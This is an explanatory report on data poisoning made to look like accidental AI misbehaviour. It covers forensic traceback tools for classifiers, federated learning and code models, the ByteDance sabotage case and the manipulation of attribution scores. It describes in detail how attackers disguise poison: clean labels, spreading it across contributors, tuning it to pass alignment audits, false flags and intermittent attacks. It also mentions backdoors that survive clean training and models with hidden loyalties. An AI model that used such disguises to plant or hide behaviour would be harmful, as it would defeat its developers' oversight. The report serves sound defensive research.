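# Data poisoning disguised as accidental AI misbehaviour

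## What an investigator must establish when a model misbehaves

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Much of the research on it concerns how such attacks work and how to block them. When a model already in use misbehaves, an investigator also has to work out whether an attacker or ordinary training caused the behaviour. An attacker who expects that investigation has a reason to make the poisoning look like an accident.

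In a hypothetical case, a firm uses an AI assistant for purchasing advice, and its staff notice that the assistant recommends one cloud-storage company more often than that company's prices or reliability justify, even to users who have asked for the cheapest option. Someone may have planted the preference, such as an employee of the storage company or a contractor who wrote some of the training examples. The model may instead have picked it up by accident from enthusiastic web posts about a popular product, and the bad advice would read the same in either case.

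### How a preference gets into a model

A language model acquires its behaviour in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the public web. During fine-tuning, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many developers also use distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). For an investigator, the stages differ mainly in who had access. Millions of strangers wrote the pretraining text, employees and contractors usually wrote the fine-tuning examples, and distilled data come from a teacher model whose own training may be unknown to the people using it. A student can even acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, which researchers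 call subliminal learning.

An attacker can poison any of these stages. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) separates targeted attacks, which make the model produce outputs the attacker chose, from nontargeted attacks, which degrade its general performance. A planted preference for a storage company is targeted. Anand cites a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, in which 250 tampered documents were enough to create a backdoor in a large language model. A few hundred files are easy to miss in such a large and varied training collection.

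A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. A backdoored purchasing assistant would advise fairly until a question contained a particular phrase, and testers who never used the phrase would see nothing wrong. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that can run computer commands. The backdoor survived this clean training and never fired on ordinary requests. With the trigger present, the largest model had an attack success rate (the share of test prompts on which it produced the attacker's command) of 92.7%, although a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts succeeded. An investigator who has checked every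 fine-tuning example and found nothing has therefore not yet ruled out sabotage.

Crude poison contains something visibly wrong, so a careful reader can throw it out. Clean-label poison is an example whose label or answer is correct, so it looks normal when someone inspects it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes in its definition that a person who checks the label by hand must find it correct. Distributed poison is spread over many examples or contributors, so that no single one stands out. An attacker can easily combine the two. For example, a large set of truthful product comparisons could come from many contributors, with the storage company winning every one. The bias would lie entirely in which comparisons were selected.

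Ordinary training can produce the same behaviour without an attacker. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that fits its training situations but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. In the standard example, an agent trained to fetch a coin in the video game CoinRun learned instead to run to the place where the coin had always been. Suppose the developers of the purchasing assistant drew their examples from a year in which the storage company really did offer the best deal. Training would have rewarded "recommend the best service" and "recommend this company" equally, so the model could have learned either. Another possible cause is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, usually writing insecure code, leads to broad bad behaviour. The data behind the bad advice might then have nothing to do with storage or purchasing.

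The attacker's truthful comparisons and the developers' unlucky year could be the same file.

### Which data, whose data, and whether anyone meant it

An investigator has to establish which data caused the behaviour, who supplied them, and whether that person intended the result. Answering one of these questions often does little to answer the others, so a complete list of the responsible examples could still leave the supplier and their intent unknown.

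The technical part of the investigation is traceback, which means working back from an observed misbehaviour to the training examples that caused it, using evidence in the data and the model itself. The investigator can search for examples that mention the company, estimate how strongly each one pushed the model towards the biased answers, or, if the budget allows, retrain without the suspected examples and check whether the bias disappears. Precision is the share of flagged examples that did cause the misbehaviour, and recall is the share of the examples that caused it that were flagged. If a traceback flags 100 examples, 80 of them correctly, and the training set held 200 that caused the misbehaviour, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Low precision throws suspicion on innocent contributors, while low recall means the developer may clean the data, retrain, and see the same behaviour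 again.

Attackers can make poisoned data harder to trace by using clean labels, distributing the data widely and keeping the quantity small. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports planting biased refusals in language models by controlling as little as 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, and describes the attack as challenging to detect with current forensic methods because its footprint is so small. The paper also notes that what counts as well-aligned behaviour is partly a matter of opinion, so it can be hard to call a training example benign or malicious even after finding it. A better detector would not remove this difficulty, because reviewers can disagree about whether a refusal is sensible caution or censorship.

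To establish who supplied the data, an investigator has to check records and question people. Ideally there is a provenance record, a log of where each piece of training data came from, who added it and when. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on models with a hidden disposition to serve some person or organisation, argues that sabotage can leave evidence that an accident does not. An attacker has to intervene in the training process from outside, through an interface that the developer controls, and this can leave traces in logs, data, changes to the model's weights (its learned numbers) or the history of code edits. Misbehaviour that arises from training alone involves no intrusion, so it leaves no such traces.

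That seems right for an employee who edits a company's fine-tuning set, but it is weaker for somebody who posts text on the public web and waits. In that case, the only event at the interface is the developer's own crawler fetching a page, as it did with countless others. Some training arrangements also hide contributions by design. In federated learning, many parties train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, and *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* notes that the operator cannot observe those data directly. Even a good log usually leads only to an account, which an attacker may have stolen or borrowed. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists the possible attackers as outside actors (such as a foreign power), company insiders, misaligned AI systems, and combinations of these.

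Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. Suppose perfect records show that the storage company's marketing department put up a thousand glowing posts. This is poisoning if the department wanted to bias AI models, but if it wanted human customers to read the posts, it is advertising and the model's bias is an unplanned side effect. The data and the source are the same in both cases, so investigators need other evidence, such as messages, payments, signs that somebody tested whether the model had changed, or attempts to conceal the activity. An attacker can weaken much of this evidence by adding only material that someone in that job might have added anyway.

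Courts also treat what someone did and why they did it as separate questions. ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco overturned a former Google engineer's convictions for economic espionage because the evidence did not prove that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The verdict that he had stolen the trade secrets stood. Investigators can also misjudge a motive by inferring it from the damage. 星島日報's *AI算法工程師為私用算力 刪除公司89TB遊戲數據遭判刑* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing who received five years and ten months in prison for wiping 89 terabytes of a games division's training data and models in 17 hours. The engineer wanted to free up server space for private use, though the damage looks like the result of a grudge.

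The model's behaviour can be evidence of intent in one situation, when it depends on an arbitrary trigger. If the assistant favours the storage company only after a meaningless string of words, an accident is very hard to believe, because ordinary training is unlikely to tie a preference to such a cue. A trigger therefore hides the behaviour from testers, but reveals that it was deliberate once someone finds the trigger. An attacker who cares most about passing for an accident may do better with no trigger and a mild bias that shows all the time.

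Anti-forensics are measures an attacker takes to mislead a later investigation. They work best as part of an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence or forensic tool it will face. The essay on secret loyalties emphasises this point. An attacker who knows which alignment audits (structured searches for hidden goals or bad behaviour in a trained model) a developer runs can keep adjusting the poison until the model passes them, whereas faults that arise by accident in training are not tailored to the audits. A tool that reliably catches accidental faults may therefore do much worse against an attacker who has studied it.

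### Weighing sabotage against accident

Proof will often be out of reach, which leaves the investigator weighing one explanation against the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form in odds:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds of sabotage before it × (probability of the evidence if sabotage ÷ probability of the evidence if accident)

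The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator initially puts the odds of sabotage at 1 to 50. She then finds that most of the text praising the storage company entered the training set in one week from one account. She judges that she would see this in 40% of sabotage cases and 2% of accidents, so the ratio is 20. The new odds are 20 to 50, which is a probability of 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. That would justify a serious inquiry but hardly an accusation.

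A more careful attacker could spread the praise across many long-established accounts over several years. The investigator would expect this pattern in 40% of sabotage cases and 20% of accidents, so the ratio falls to 2, the odds of sabotage to 2 to 50, and the probability to about 4%.

Disguise works by making the evidence equally likely under sabotage and accident, so the attacker doesn't need to make sabotage look impossible. With a likelihood ratio of 1, an investigator who starts out thinking sabotage is rare, with a probability of about 2%, will still think so after seeing the evidence.

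By the same arithmetic, evidence that would normally clear people counts for less. Suppose a search for traces finds nothing in 95% of accidents. If half of all saboteurs were careless enough to leave traces, finding none would halve the probability of sabotage, from about 2% to about 1%. If only one in ten were that careless, the probability would stay close to 2%.

Investigators can strengthen a case by combining independent findings, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two such findings, each 20 times likelier under sabotage, would raise the odds of sabotage from 1:50 to 400:50, a probability of about 89%. A login record can therefore still expose an attacker who has disguised the data perfectly. But the findings may not be independent, since one careful person may have disguised both the data and the logs. The prior is also weak, because the 1:50 odds are invented for this example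 and a real investigator would have few solved cases from which to estimate them.

### Whether anyone has done it

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed model and disguising the result as an accident. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because investigators would have recorded a successfully disguised attack as an ordinary training fault.

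The poisoning campaigns that have made the news were open about their aims. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that supplies website owners with corrupted data to hide in their pages for AI crawlers, and that states on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) covers a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads false text for the same purpose. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, though this may not have been data poisoning, because a search summary can repeat a false page without any training on it. Although their intent is clear, both campaigns spread the work over many contributors, which would make it difficult to trace a particular fault to a particular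 person.

The closest case to a disguised attack comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The case involved sabotage of training runs, mostly through altered code, rather than a deployed model. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said that he acted because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, and that the interference did not affect its official projects.

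Two years later, former colleagues published a much more serious account. They allege, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), that the sabotage imitated sporadic hardware trouble and numerical errors, and that the intern sat in on the debugging meetings, where he could learn what his colleagues suspected and adjust his methods. If true, this was a very direct form of anti-forensics. These are one side's allegations, and he denies having poisoned anything. In 虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026), he says he manually stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. The colleagues say the sabotage lasted four months and affected at least two projects.

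By the colleagues' account, the team could not tell for weeks whether the failures came from hardware, data, settings or code. Then, while looking into another fault, somebody happened to notice altered library code on one machine. The login records for that machine listed one person besides its owners, and a search of his directory turned up more code of the same sort. Both sides now agree that he interfered, but they still dispute how much and why. The court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8-million-yuan claim for wrongful damage. ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 虎嗅网.

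## Tracing poisoned examples in classifiers: the Chicago study of 2022 and its successors

According to the former colleagues, finding the sabotage at ByteDance took some luck. Poisoned training data are even harder to find by chance, since each example may look ordinary. *Poison Forensics*, by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2022), proposed a systematic search, introducing traceback for deep neural networks. As far as the team knew, nobody had taken a forensic approach to such poisoning before.

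The 2022 Chicago study dealt with classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. The investigation starts from a single wrong answer, such as a face-recognition system that takes a stranger for an employee. The investigator has the photograph, the wrong name, the model and all of its training data, but doesn't know whether an attack took place or, if so, what kind. The attacker may control up to half of the training data but cannot alter the training process.

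Even with all this evidence, the poisoned examples are hard to find. Every training example changes the model's parameters slightly, so in a sense every example contributed to the wrong answer. A set of a million images has too many possible combinations to check them all.

### Why it fails to score examples one at a time

Statisticians already had a tool that seems made for this job. An influence function estimates how much the model's loss on a test input would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The loss measures how far the model is from giving a certain answer, so a low loss on the wrong name means that the model is confident of the wrong name. The formula is:

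influence of example z on test input t = −(gradient at t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient at z)

A gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would raise the loss fastest. The Hessian, H, describes how the average loss over the training set curves around the trained model's parameters. Roughly, an example has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that affects the loss on the test input.

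Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a simple backdoor attack against a classifier of small images, and both precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, which has more than a million larger images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Much of the computing time goes to the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss that is enormous for a deep network. The formula also relies on an approximation that works well for simple models but poorly for deep ones.

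The accuracy is also poor because poisoning usually relies on many examples at once. The backdoor in this test came from about 5,000 poisoned images, a tenth of the training set, which all taught the model the same thing. If one were removed, the rest would teach it just as well. A method that measures each image's contribution separately will therefore find that no image contributed much.

### Cluster, unlearn, discard

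The Chicago method looks for guilty groups, and it gets to them by removing innocent ones.

The Chicago method begins by measuring how each training example affects the model. For every example, the investigator computes the gradient that would push the model towards giving every category the same probability, as if it had learned nothing from that example. To save time, the investigator uses only the network's last layer, and for large models a small random part of that layer is enough. Examples that affect the model in similar ways have similar gradients, even if they look nothing alike.

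A standard clustering algorithm then divides the examples into two groups by their gradients. The investigator makes the model "unlearn" one group by training it a little further, so that its predictions for that group become uncertain while its answers on all the other data stay the same. This substitutes for retraining from scratch without the group and takes less compute.

The investigator now runs the suspicious input through the model again. If the model is at least as confident of the wrong answer as before, the unlearned group was not responsible, and the investigator sets it aside. The remaining examples go back to the clustering step. When the investigator can't split off and clear any more groups, the search ends, and the investigator treats the remaining examples as the poison.

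In the simple backdoor test, the average loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09, or about 91% confidence. Unlearning a harmless group lowered the loss to 0.02, or about 98% confidence. Unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence. Because the gap is so wide, the investigator only needs to determine whether each group contributed, without measuring exactly how much.

It may seem odd that the model becomes more confident of the wrong answer when it forgets harmless data. The reason is that the poison then makes up a larger share of what remains. Shan and colleagues prove a version of this. Let b be the harmless share of the training data before a group is removed and b′ the share afterwards. Let F be the best model for the full data and F′ the best model for the reduced data, and write Lp for a model's loss on poisoned inputs. F does at least as well as F′ on the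 full mixture, and F′ does at least as well as F on the reduced one. Combining these two facts so that the losses on harmless data cancel out leaves:

(b − b′) × (Lp(F) − Lp(F′)) ≥ 0

If the reduced model is better at the attacker's task, the second bracket is positive, so b′ cannot be larger than b. The removed group therefore had no higher a proportion of poisoned examples than the remaining data. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model. A second proof drops that assumption but requires a loss with a single smooth valley, which deep networks don't have, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

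### Six attacks

The team tested six published attacks. Three were dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker can also put false labels on the poisoned examples. All three planted backdoors in image classifiers, and one used ordinary eyeglasses worn in real photographs as the trigger. The other three were clean-label attacks. Two of these used no trigger and made the model misclassify one specific picture, and the third planted a backdoor in a malware detector so that it would classify malicious files as safe.

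The nine test cases, spread over five datasets, each had 1,000 wrong answers to trace. Precision was at least 98.4% in every case and recall at least 96.8%. For the simple backdoor on small images, precision was 99.5% and recall 98.9%, so out of roughly 5,000 poisoned images the method would find about 4,945 and wrongly flag about 25 harmless ones. Clean-label poison took more work because it lies closer to the harmless data. One clean-label attack on the same set of images needed 10.7 rounds of clustering on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple backdoor. A full trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

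Shan and colleagues also tested how much the poison they had missed contributed to the eyeglasses attack. When they removed the missed photographs from the training set and launched the attack again, its success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned photographs at random lowered it by 1.02%. The missed poison was mostly ineffective. Missing it is acceptable to a developer who only wants to repair the model, but it may not be to an investigator looking for everyone who took part, since a conspirator whose poison failed would go unnoticed.

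For comparison, the team took four existing defences designed to spot poison before an attack and used them after one. Two worked well against the simpler backdoors, but on the eyeglasses attack one of them had a precision of 43% and the other found nothing. The other two defences, built for clean-label poison, had between 34% and 58% precision on the attacks without a trigger. Such defences have to search for anything unusual, whereas a traceback starts from a known wrong answer and can search for what produced it.

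Investigators can therefore find the data responsible for misbehaviour in these classifiers. The method produces a list of files but does not identify their source. Shan and colleagues say that assigning responsibility also requires trustworthy provenance records, which they treat as an open problem.

The study assumes the attacker's intent, but the files would often be good evidence of it. Thousands of photographs with the same yellow square and the same false label would be hard to explain as an accident. Clean-label poison of this type also shows signs of design, because somebody has computed faint changes to each picture, and an investigator who finds an original can compare the two. The truthful product comparisons from the purchasing example would show no such signs, so a traceback might find every one of them without revealing why they were there.

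### What disguise cost the attacker

The team then simulated an attacker who could read all of the training data, knew the model's design and exactly how the forensic tool measures examples, and could change each value in a poisoned input by up to 10%.

The most direct disguise was to adjust the poison until its gradients resembled those of harmless data, so that the clustering step would group the two together. The results for an attack on a face-recognition model are shown below, and a smaller distance means a better disguise.

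| Distance from harmless data | Attack success rate | Precision of traceback | Recall of traceback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 434.5 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 290.4 | 89.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 184.8 | 64.3% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| 110.3 | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| 59.0 | 0% | nothing to trace | nothing to trace |

The attack failed long before the traceback did. The result was similar when the attacker added filler data, harmless examples designed to sit between the poison and the ordinary data and blur the boundary. With 10,000 of them in the face-recognition task, attack success dropped to 21.0% and the traceback's precision to 94.1%, while its recall stayed at 98.7%. With 15,000, the attack no longer worked. A clean-label attack on small images was even more fragile, and ten filler images cut its success from 86.1% to 13.1%.

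The tool compares examples by their effect on the model. An attacker can make a poisoned picture look harmless without weakening the attack, but cannot make it affect the model as harmless data would without losing the effect the attack needs. A published attack called TaCT supports this explanation. It makes poisoned and clean images indistinguishable by the signals they produce inside the network, which defeats several defences, but it lowered the precision and recall of the traceback by less than four points.

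Other disguises failed for a different reason. When the team tried to push the poison into two separate clusters, the attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time, but the clusters eventually stopped moving apart, and the tracing's precision and recall stayed at about 97%. Poisoned examples with the same trigger and target have the same effect on the model, so they end up together. Adding more poison didn't help the attacker much either. Even when half of the training data was poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

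These results are encouraging, although the people who built the tool also designed most of the attacks on it, which is a common weakness in such tests. The tests also covered only attackers who were trying to stop the investigator from finding the poison. A saboteur who wants the result to pass for an accident can let the investigator find the poison, provided that it looks like something an honest contributor might have supplied.

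### Errors that no poison caused

Classifiers make many mistakes without being poisoned, so an investigator has to know whether a wrong answer is worth tracing. Shan and colleagues test for this with the first round of their method, which splits the training data into two groups and has the model unlearn each one separately. An ordinary error tends to depend on fine details of the model, and unlearning any large part of the training data disturbs those details. If the model becomes less confident of the wrong answer whichever group it unlearns, the investigator cannot clear either group and concludes that poison was not the cause.

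They tried this on 100 ordinary errors from each of their five datasets and on 2,000 errors from evasion attacks, in which someone tampers with the input to a finished model rather than its training data. The test correctly ruled out poisoning in all 2,500 cases.

That is a strong result for isolated slips, but it is much weaker evidence about the accidents that most closely resemble sabotage. A careless contractor might mislabel a batch of photographs, or the developers of the purchasing assistant might collect their examples in a year when one storage company really did have the best prices. In both cases a distinct group of examples would teach the model the bad behaviour, and unlearning that group would remove it, so the test would probably report poison. The test detects whether a particular body of data is responsible, and honest mistakes can produce such a body of data too. The team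 did not try any accident of this kind.

Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which the attacker crafts a misclassified input so that the traceback leads to an innocent data provider. They expect this to be difficult, since the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to satisfy more conditions at once, but they didn't test it. They advise against blaming anyone based on the traceback tool alone, and recommend reliable records of where the data came from and a human check before any lasting decision.

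### When several contributors share the poison

In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied distributed poison where it is hardest to trace, in systems that let organisations such as hospitals train a joint model under encryption without seeing each other's data. Investigators cannot inspect individual records in these systems and try only to identify the data owners who supplied the poison.

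Camel, an earlier tool for this setting, took one data owner at a time, made the model unlearn everything that owner had contributed, and checked whether the wrong answer went away. This works when only one owner supplied the poison. If two hospitals supply the same poison, however, the model can unlearn either hospital's data and the other's copy still maintains the backdoor. The wrong answer therefore persists in both tests, and neither hospital appears responsible.

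Rose and colleagues prove that better unlearning would not solve this. If a model is flexible enough to fit both the clean data and the poison perfectly, every mixture of the two leads to the same set of best models, however small the share of poison. Removing one of several copies changes only the proportions, so in this idealised setting even full retraining without the suspect clears every member of the group. Approximate unlearning does somewhat better in practice because it does not reproduce full retraining exactly.

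This criticism applies less directly to the full Chicago method, which clusters the data, regardless of owner, before it unlearns anything. Poison from four owners can therefore end up in the same cluster. Rose and colleagues compared their tool with owner-by-owner unlearning and did not run the full Chicago system, which would take a lot of computation under encryption.

Their remedy, UTrace, drops unlearning and compares gradients. At several saved points during training, it measures the angle between the gradient of a training example and the gradient of the wrong answer. If the two point the same way, learning the example also taught the model the wrong answer. In symbols:

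score of an example = sum over saved points of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

The learning rate is the size of the training step at that point. An owner's score is the average score of that owner's highest-scoring examples (32 in the image tests), so that a few poisoned records are not averaged out by thousands of clean ones. An example's score does not depend on how many copies other owners hold, which removes the problem of the two hospitals.

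The main tests had ten data owners, one to four of whom were malicious. The researchers set the accusation threshold so that ordinary errors would lead to false accusations only 0.1% of the time. The table gives the share of malicious owners each method identified on a set of small images.

| Attack | Unlearning, one culprit | Unlearning, four culprits | UTrace, one culprit | UTrace, four culprits |
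|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Backdoor designed to defeat unlearning | 22.1% | 0% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| Attack on a small group of similar images | 92.1% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Clean-label attack on one image | 25.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 79.4% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace is clearly better against the backdoor designed to defeat unlearning, and it also performs better when the target is a small group of images. Unlearning identifies every culprit in the simple backdoor, but it also flags up to 2.5% of innocent owners, far more than the threshold was supposed to allow.

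The last two rows are discouraging. Clean labels and several contributors together defeated both methods almost completely, and a saboteur who wants to look innocent would be most likely to combine these two measures. Rose and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the small amount of poison and the faintness of the changes, and suggest that an investigator might need several wrong answers instead of one.

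When four owners shared the clean-label attack on one image, UTrace identified no one as malicious, but the owner it ranked highest was malicious in every trial. The scores were informative but too weak to justify an accusation at the chosen standard of proof. An investigator could reasonably use such a ranking to decide whose records to examine first.

The tool also depends on honest reports. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever submits the wrong answer for investigation is not malicious, because a hostile user could pick errors that incriminate a particular data owner. This is another way to create a false flag, though cryptographic safeguards from earlier work could make it harder.

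### Honest participants who look guilty

A similar problem arises in federated learning, where participants send a server only their changes to the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a tool for that server. The server saves the participants' updates at regular intervals. After a wrong answer comes to light, it estimates how much each participant's updates pushed the model towards that answer.

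Used alone, this estimate can implicate honest participants. Suppose the model has mistaken another object for a cucumber. The attacker pushed the model towards "cucumber" for that object, but an honest participant with thousands of genuine cucumber pictures also pushed it towards "cucumber" for almost any input. In most of the tests, a version of the tool that used only this estimate flagged at least 10% of the honest participants.

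Jia and colleagues solve this with a second score, which measures how far each participant pushed the model towards calling an unrelated input, which can be random noise, a cucumber. The honest supplier of cucumber data scores highly on both inputs, while the attacker scores highly mainly on the misclassified one. With both scores, the tool sorted between 95% and 100% of participants correctly in 15 combinations of attack and dataset, and it never flagged more than 3.8% of the honest ones. Most tests had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. An adapted version of the Chicago method sorted between 60% and 100% correctly, even though the researchers gave it access to the participants' private data, and it often flagged an eighth or more of the honest participants.

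The second score is of wider interest because it provides evidence about whether a behaviour was planted. It separates specific effects from general ones, and a targeted attack shifts the model in one place, whereas an honest contributor's lopsided data shifts it broadly. The score would fail against an attacker who wants a broad shift, such as a mild preference for one company in all circumstances.

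Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who held back to escape detection. When participants attacked in only a fifth of the training rounds, chosen at random, the attack's success rate fell from 68.2% to 20.0%, and the tool missed 35% of the attackers. When they attacked in half of the rounds, the success rate was 54.5% and the tool missed 10%. The researchers call this a dilemma for the attacker, who has to make the attack less effective to hide it, and it fits the trade-off that the Chicago team found. Still, some attackers might accept a success rate of 20%. A model that gives the wrong answer one time in five also looks more like a faulty model than one that does so every time.

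### Scores that people can manipulate

All of these tools assign scores to training data, and investigators treat the scores as measures of responsibility. Developers could also use similar scores to decide how much to pay data suppliers. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a supplier can cheat, and the answer matters for forensics as well.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, imagined a supplier who is paid whenever its examples rank among the 100 most influential for some test input. The supplier could raise its pay to between 185% and 643% of the original by making small changes to its data. The largest increase came in a test that used influence functions, where the supplier provided about 1% of the data and its share of the top-100 places rose from 1.0% to 6.3%. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

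The more effective method in that test needed no knowledge of the other training data. The supplier altered each example until an earlier version of the model gave its label a low probability, while keeping the label correct. Such examples have large gradients, and influence scores tend to grow with the training example's gradient because it is a factor in the formula. An influence function can therefore give a high score to data that are merely unusual, which is another reason not to treat a high score as proof of deliberate poisoning.

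Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that a participant in federated learning can inflate its share of the credit for the joint model. They let the participant with the lowest credit out of ten add a small amount of synthetic data to its training. In one test, its share rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, moving it from tenth place to second. In the other eight, it rose from last place to between fourth and seventh. The joint model's accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of the original, and in some cases it went up. A standard filter for suspicious updates identified the manipulating participant less often than random guessing would have.

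The cheat also made most of the honest participants lose credit and a few gain some. If an investigator used such scores to decide whom to question, one participant could reorder the whole list of suspects.

The person who trains the model has still more power over the scores. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) left the training data untouched and adjusted the model so that a chosen training example would appear highly influential. Across three image datasets, they could move 64% to 88% of the chosen examples to first place in the ranking while losing at most three points of accuracy. On one dataset, they could reach 94% with a loss of 5.4 points. They used simple models built on a ready-made image network, and proved that some examples' scores cannot be manipulated this way.

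They note that nobody could detect the manipulation without access to the training process or its logs. This affects who should investigate. A developer with a reason to blame a supplier, or an employee with a reason to protect a colleague, could hand over a model that behaves normally but yields misleading scores. An outside investigator would do well to ask for the training logs too, and to repeat part of the training independently.

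In all three studies, somebody wants a high score, whereas a saboteur hiding poison would want a low one or would want someone else's to be high. Lowering a score may be harder than raising it. Raising it takes only data that are unusual in some way, but the Chicago experiments suggest that poison that no longer leaves a mark on the model also stops working. The manipulation studies do establish that a high score alone is weak evidence against anyone. The unlearning step is more reliable because it checks whether the behaviour goes away, although it has the blind spot about shared poison.

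### How much of this applies to language models

Some of these experiments involved text. Rose and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When a style of writing triggered the backdoor, UTrace identified 81% of the malicious owners, while owner-by-owner unlearning identified 5%. Wang and colleagues used a small model that generates imitation Shakespeare and raised a supplier's share of the top places from 0.35% to 0.92%, but neither this model nor RoBERTa is close to a modern assistant.

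Investigators of language models should still be able to judge data by their effect on the model, whatever the data look like, and to remove a suspected group to see whether the behaviour persists. It is harder to find a starting point for the trace. With a classifier, the investigator starts from a single answer, chosen from a fixed list, that is known to be wrong. A language model writes free text, and its fault may be a tendency that shows only over many conversations. The assistant that favours one storage company may never give an answer that is plainly wrong, so the investigator would have no obvious event from which to trace.

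Size is another obstacle. For a small image network with 100 participants, FLForensics had to store about 15 gigabytes of updates. Storage grows in proportion to the size of the model, so a language model with 7 billion parameters would require roughly 400 terabytes at the same settings. UTrace stores less because it compresses each gradient to between 8 and 64 numbers, but it still has to process every training example at every saved checkpoint. That is realistic for a fine-tuning set of thousands of examples but far more demanding for a pretraining collection.

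The proportion of poisoned data also differs. Poisoned examples made up a tenth of the training data in the Chicago image tests, while 250 documents were enough in the Alan Turing Institute's joint study of a large language model. A clustering step that repeatedly splits the data in two would have to isolate a tiny group, which none of these studies tried.

The argument that disguise destroys the attack also depends on the assumption that poison must push the model directly towards the bad behaviour, as it did in every attack in these studies. Rose and colleagues point out that poison might instead change how a network represents its inputs, and so produce the behaviour indirectly, without resembling it in any gradient. They had no example of such an attack, but they expected that one would have wide implications. Language models leave more room for indirect effects, because the route from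 training data to behaviour is longer and less well understood than in an image classifier. CodeTracer, a later tool, starts with an easier case, models that suggest computer code, where an investigator can at least point to the faulty line.

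## Tracing poisoned code suggestions in language models

Many programmers use language models to complete their code. Given an unsafe line suggested by such a model, CodeTracer, a forensic tool published in July 2026, searches for the fine-tuning files that caused the suggestion.

CodeTracer needs only the reported suggestion and the fine-tuning files. It uses no gradients, so it still works if the developer saved nothing during training. It looks for files whose content resembles the bad output, whereas the Chicago method grouped examples by their effect on the model's parameters. In tests, CodeTracer took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33 per unsafe suggestion, but it depends on the poisoned files resembling the suggestions they caused.

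### From an unsafe line to a list of files

Suppose a model suggests code that connects to a website without checking the site's security certificate. The program runs normally, but an eavesdropper could pose as the site and read whatever the program sends. Searching the training data for that exact line would miss files that do the same thing with different code, which is why attackers disguise their code.

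CodeTracer first has a language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) describe the fault. This description, or "fingerprint", records the type of vulnerability, a standard version of the unsafe code, other ways of writing that code and a plain-language explanation of the danger.

The second step narrows the search to 500 files. CodeTracer splits every fine-tuning file into functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. A smaller model turns each function into a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. Each file's score is the similarity between the unsafe snippet and the file's closest function. A language model then checks each of the 500 highest-scoring files against the fingerprint to determine whether that file is responsible for the unsafe logic.

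The developers tested what each step contributes by removing or replacing it. Without the fingerprint, the tool missed 31% to 51% of the poisoned files. It missed 40% to 95% when it retrieved files by ordinary text similarity, and 40% to 85% when a clustering algorithm replaced the final judgement. The full version missed at most 3% on the same vulnerability.

### Twenty files among eighty thousand

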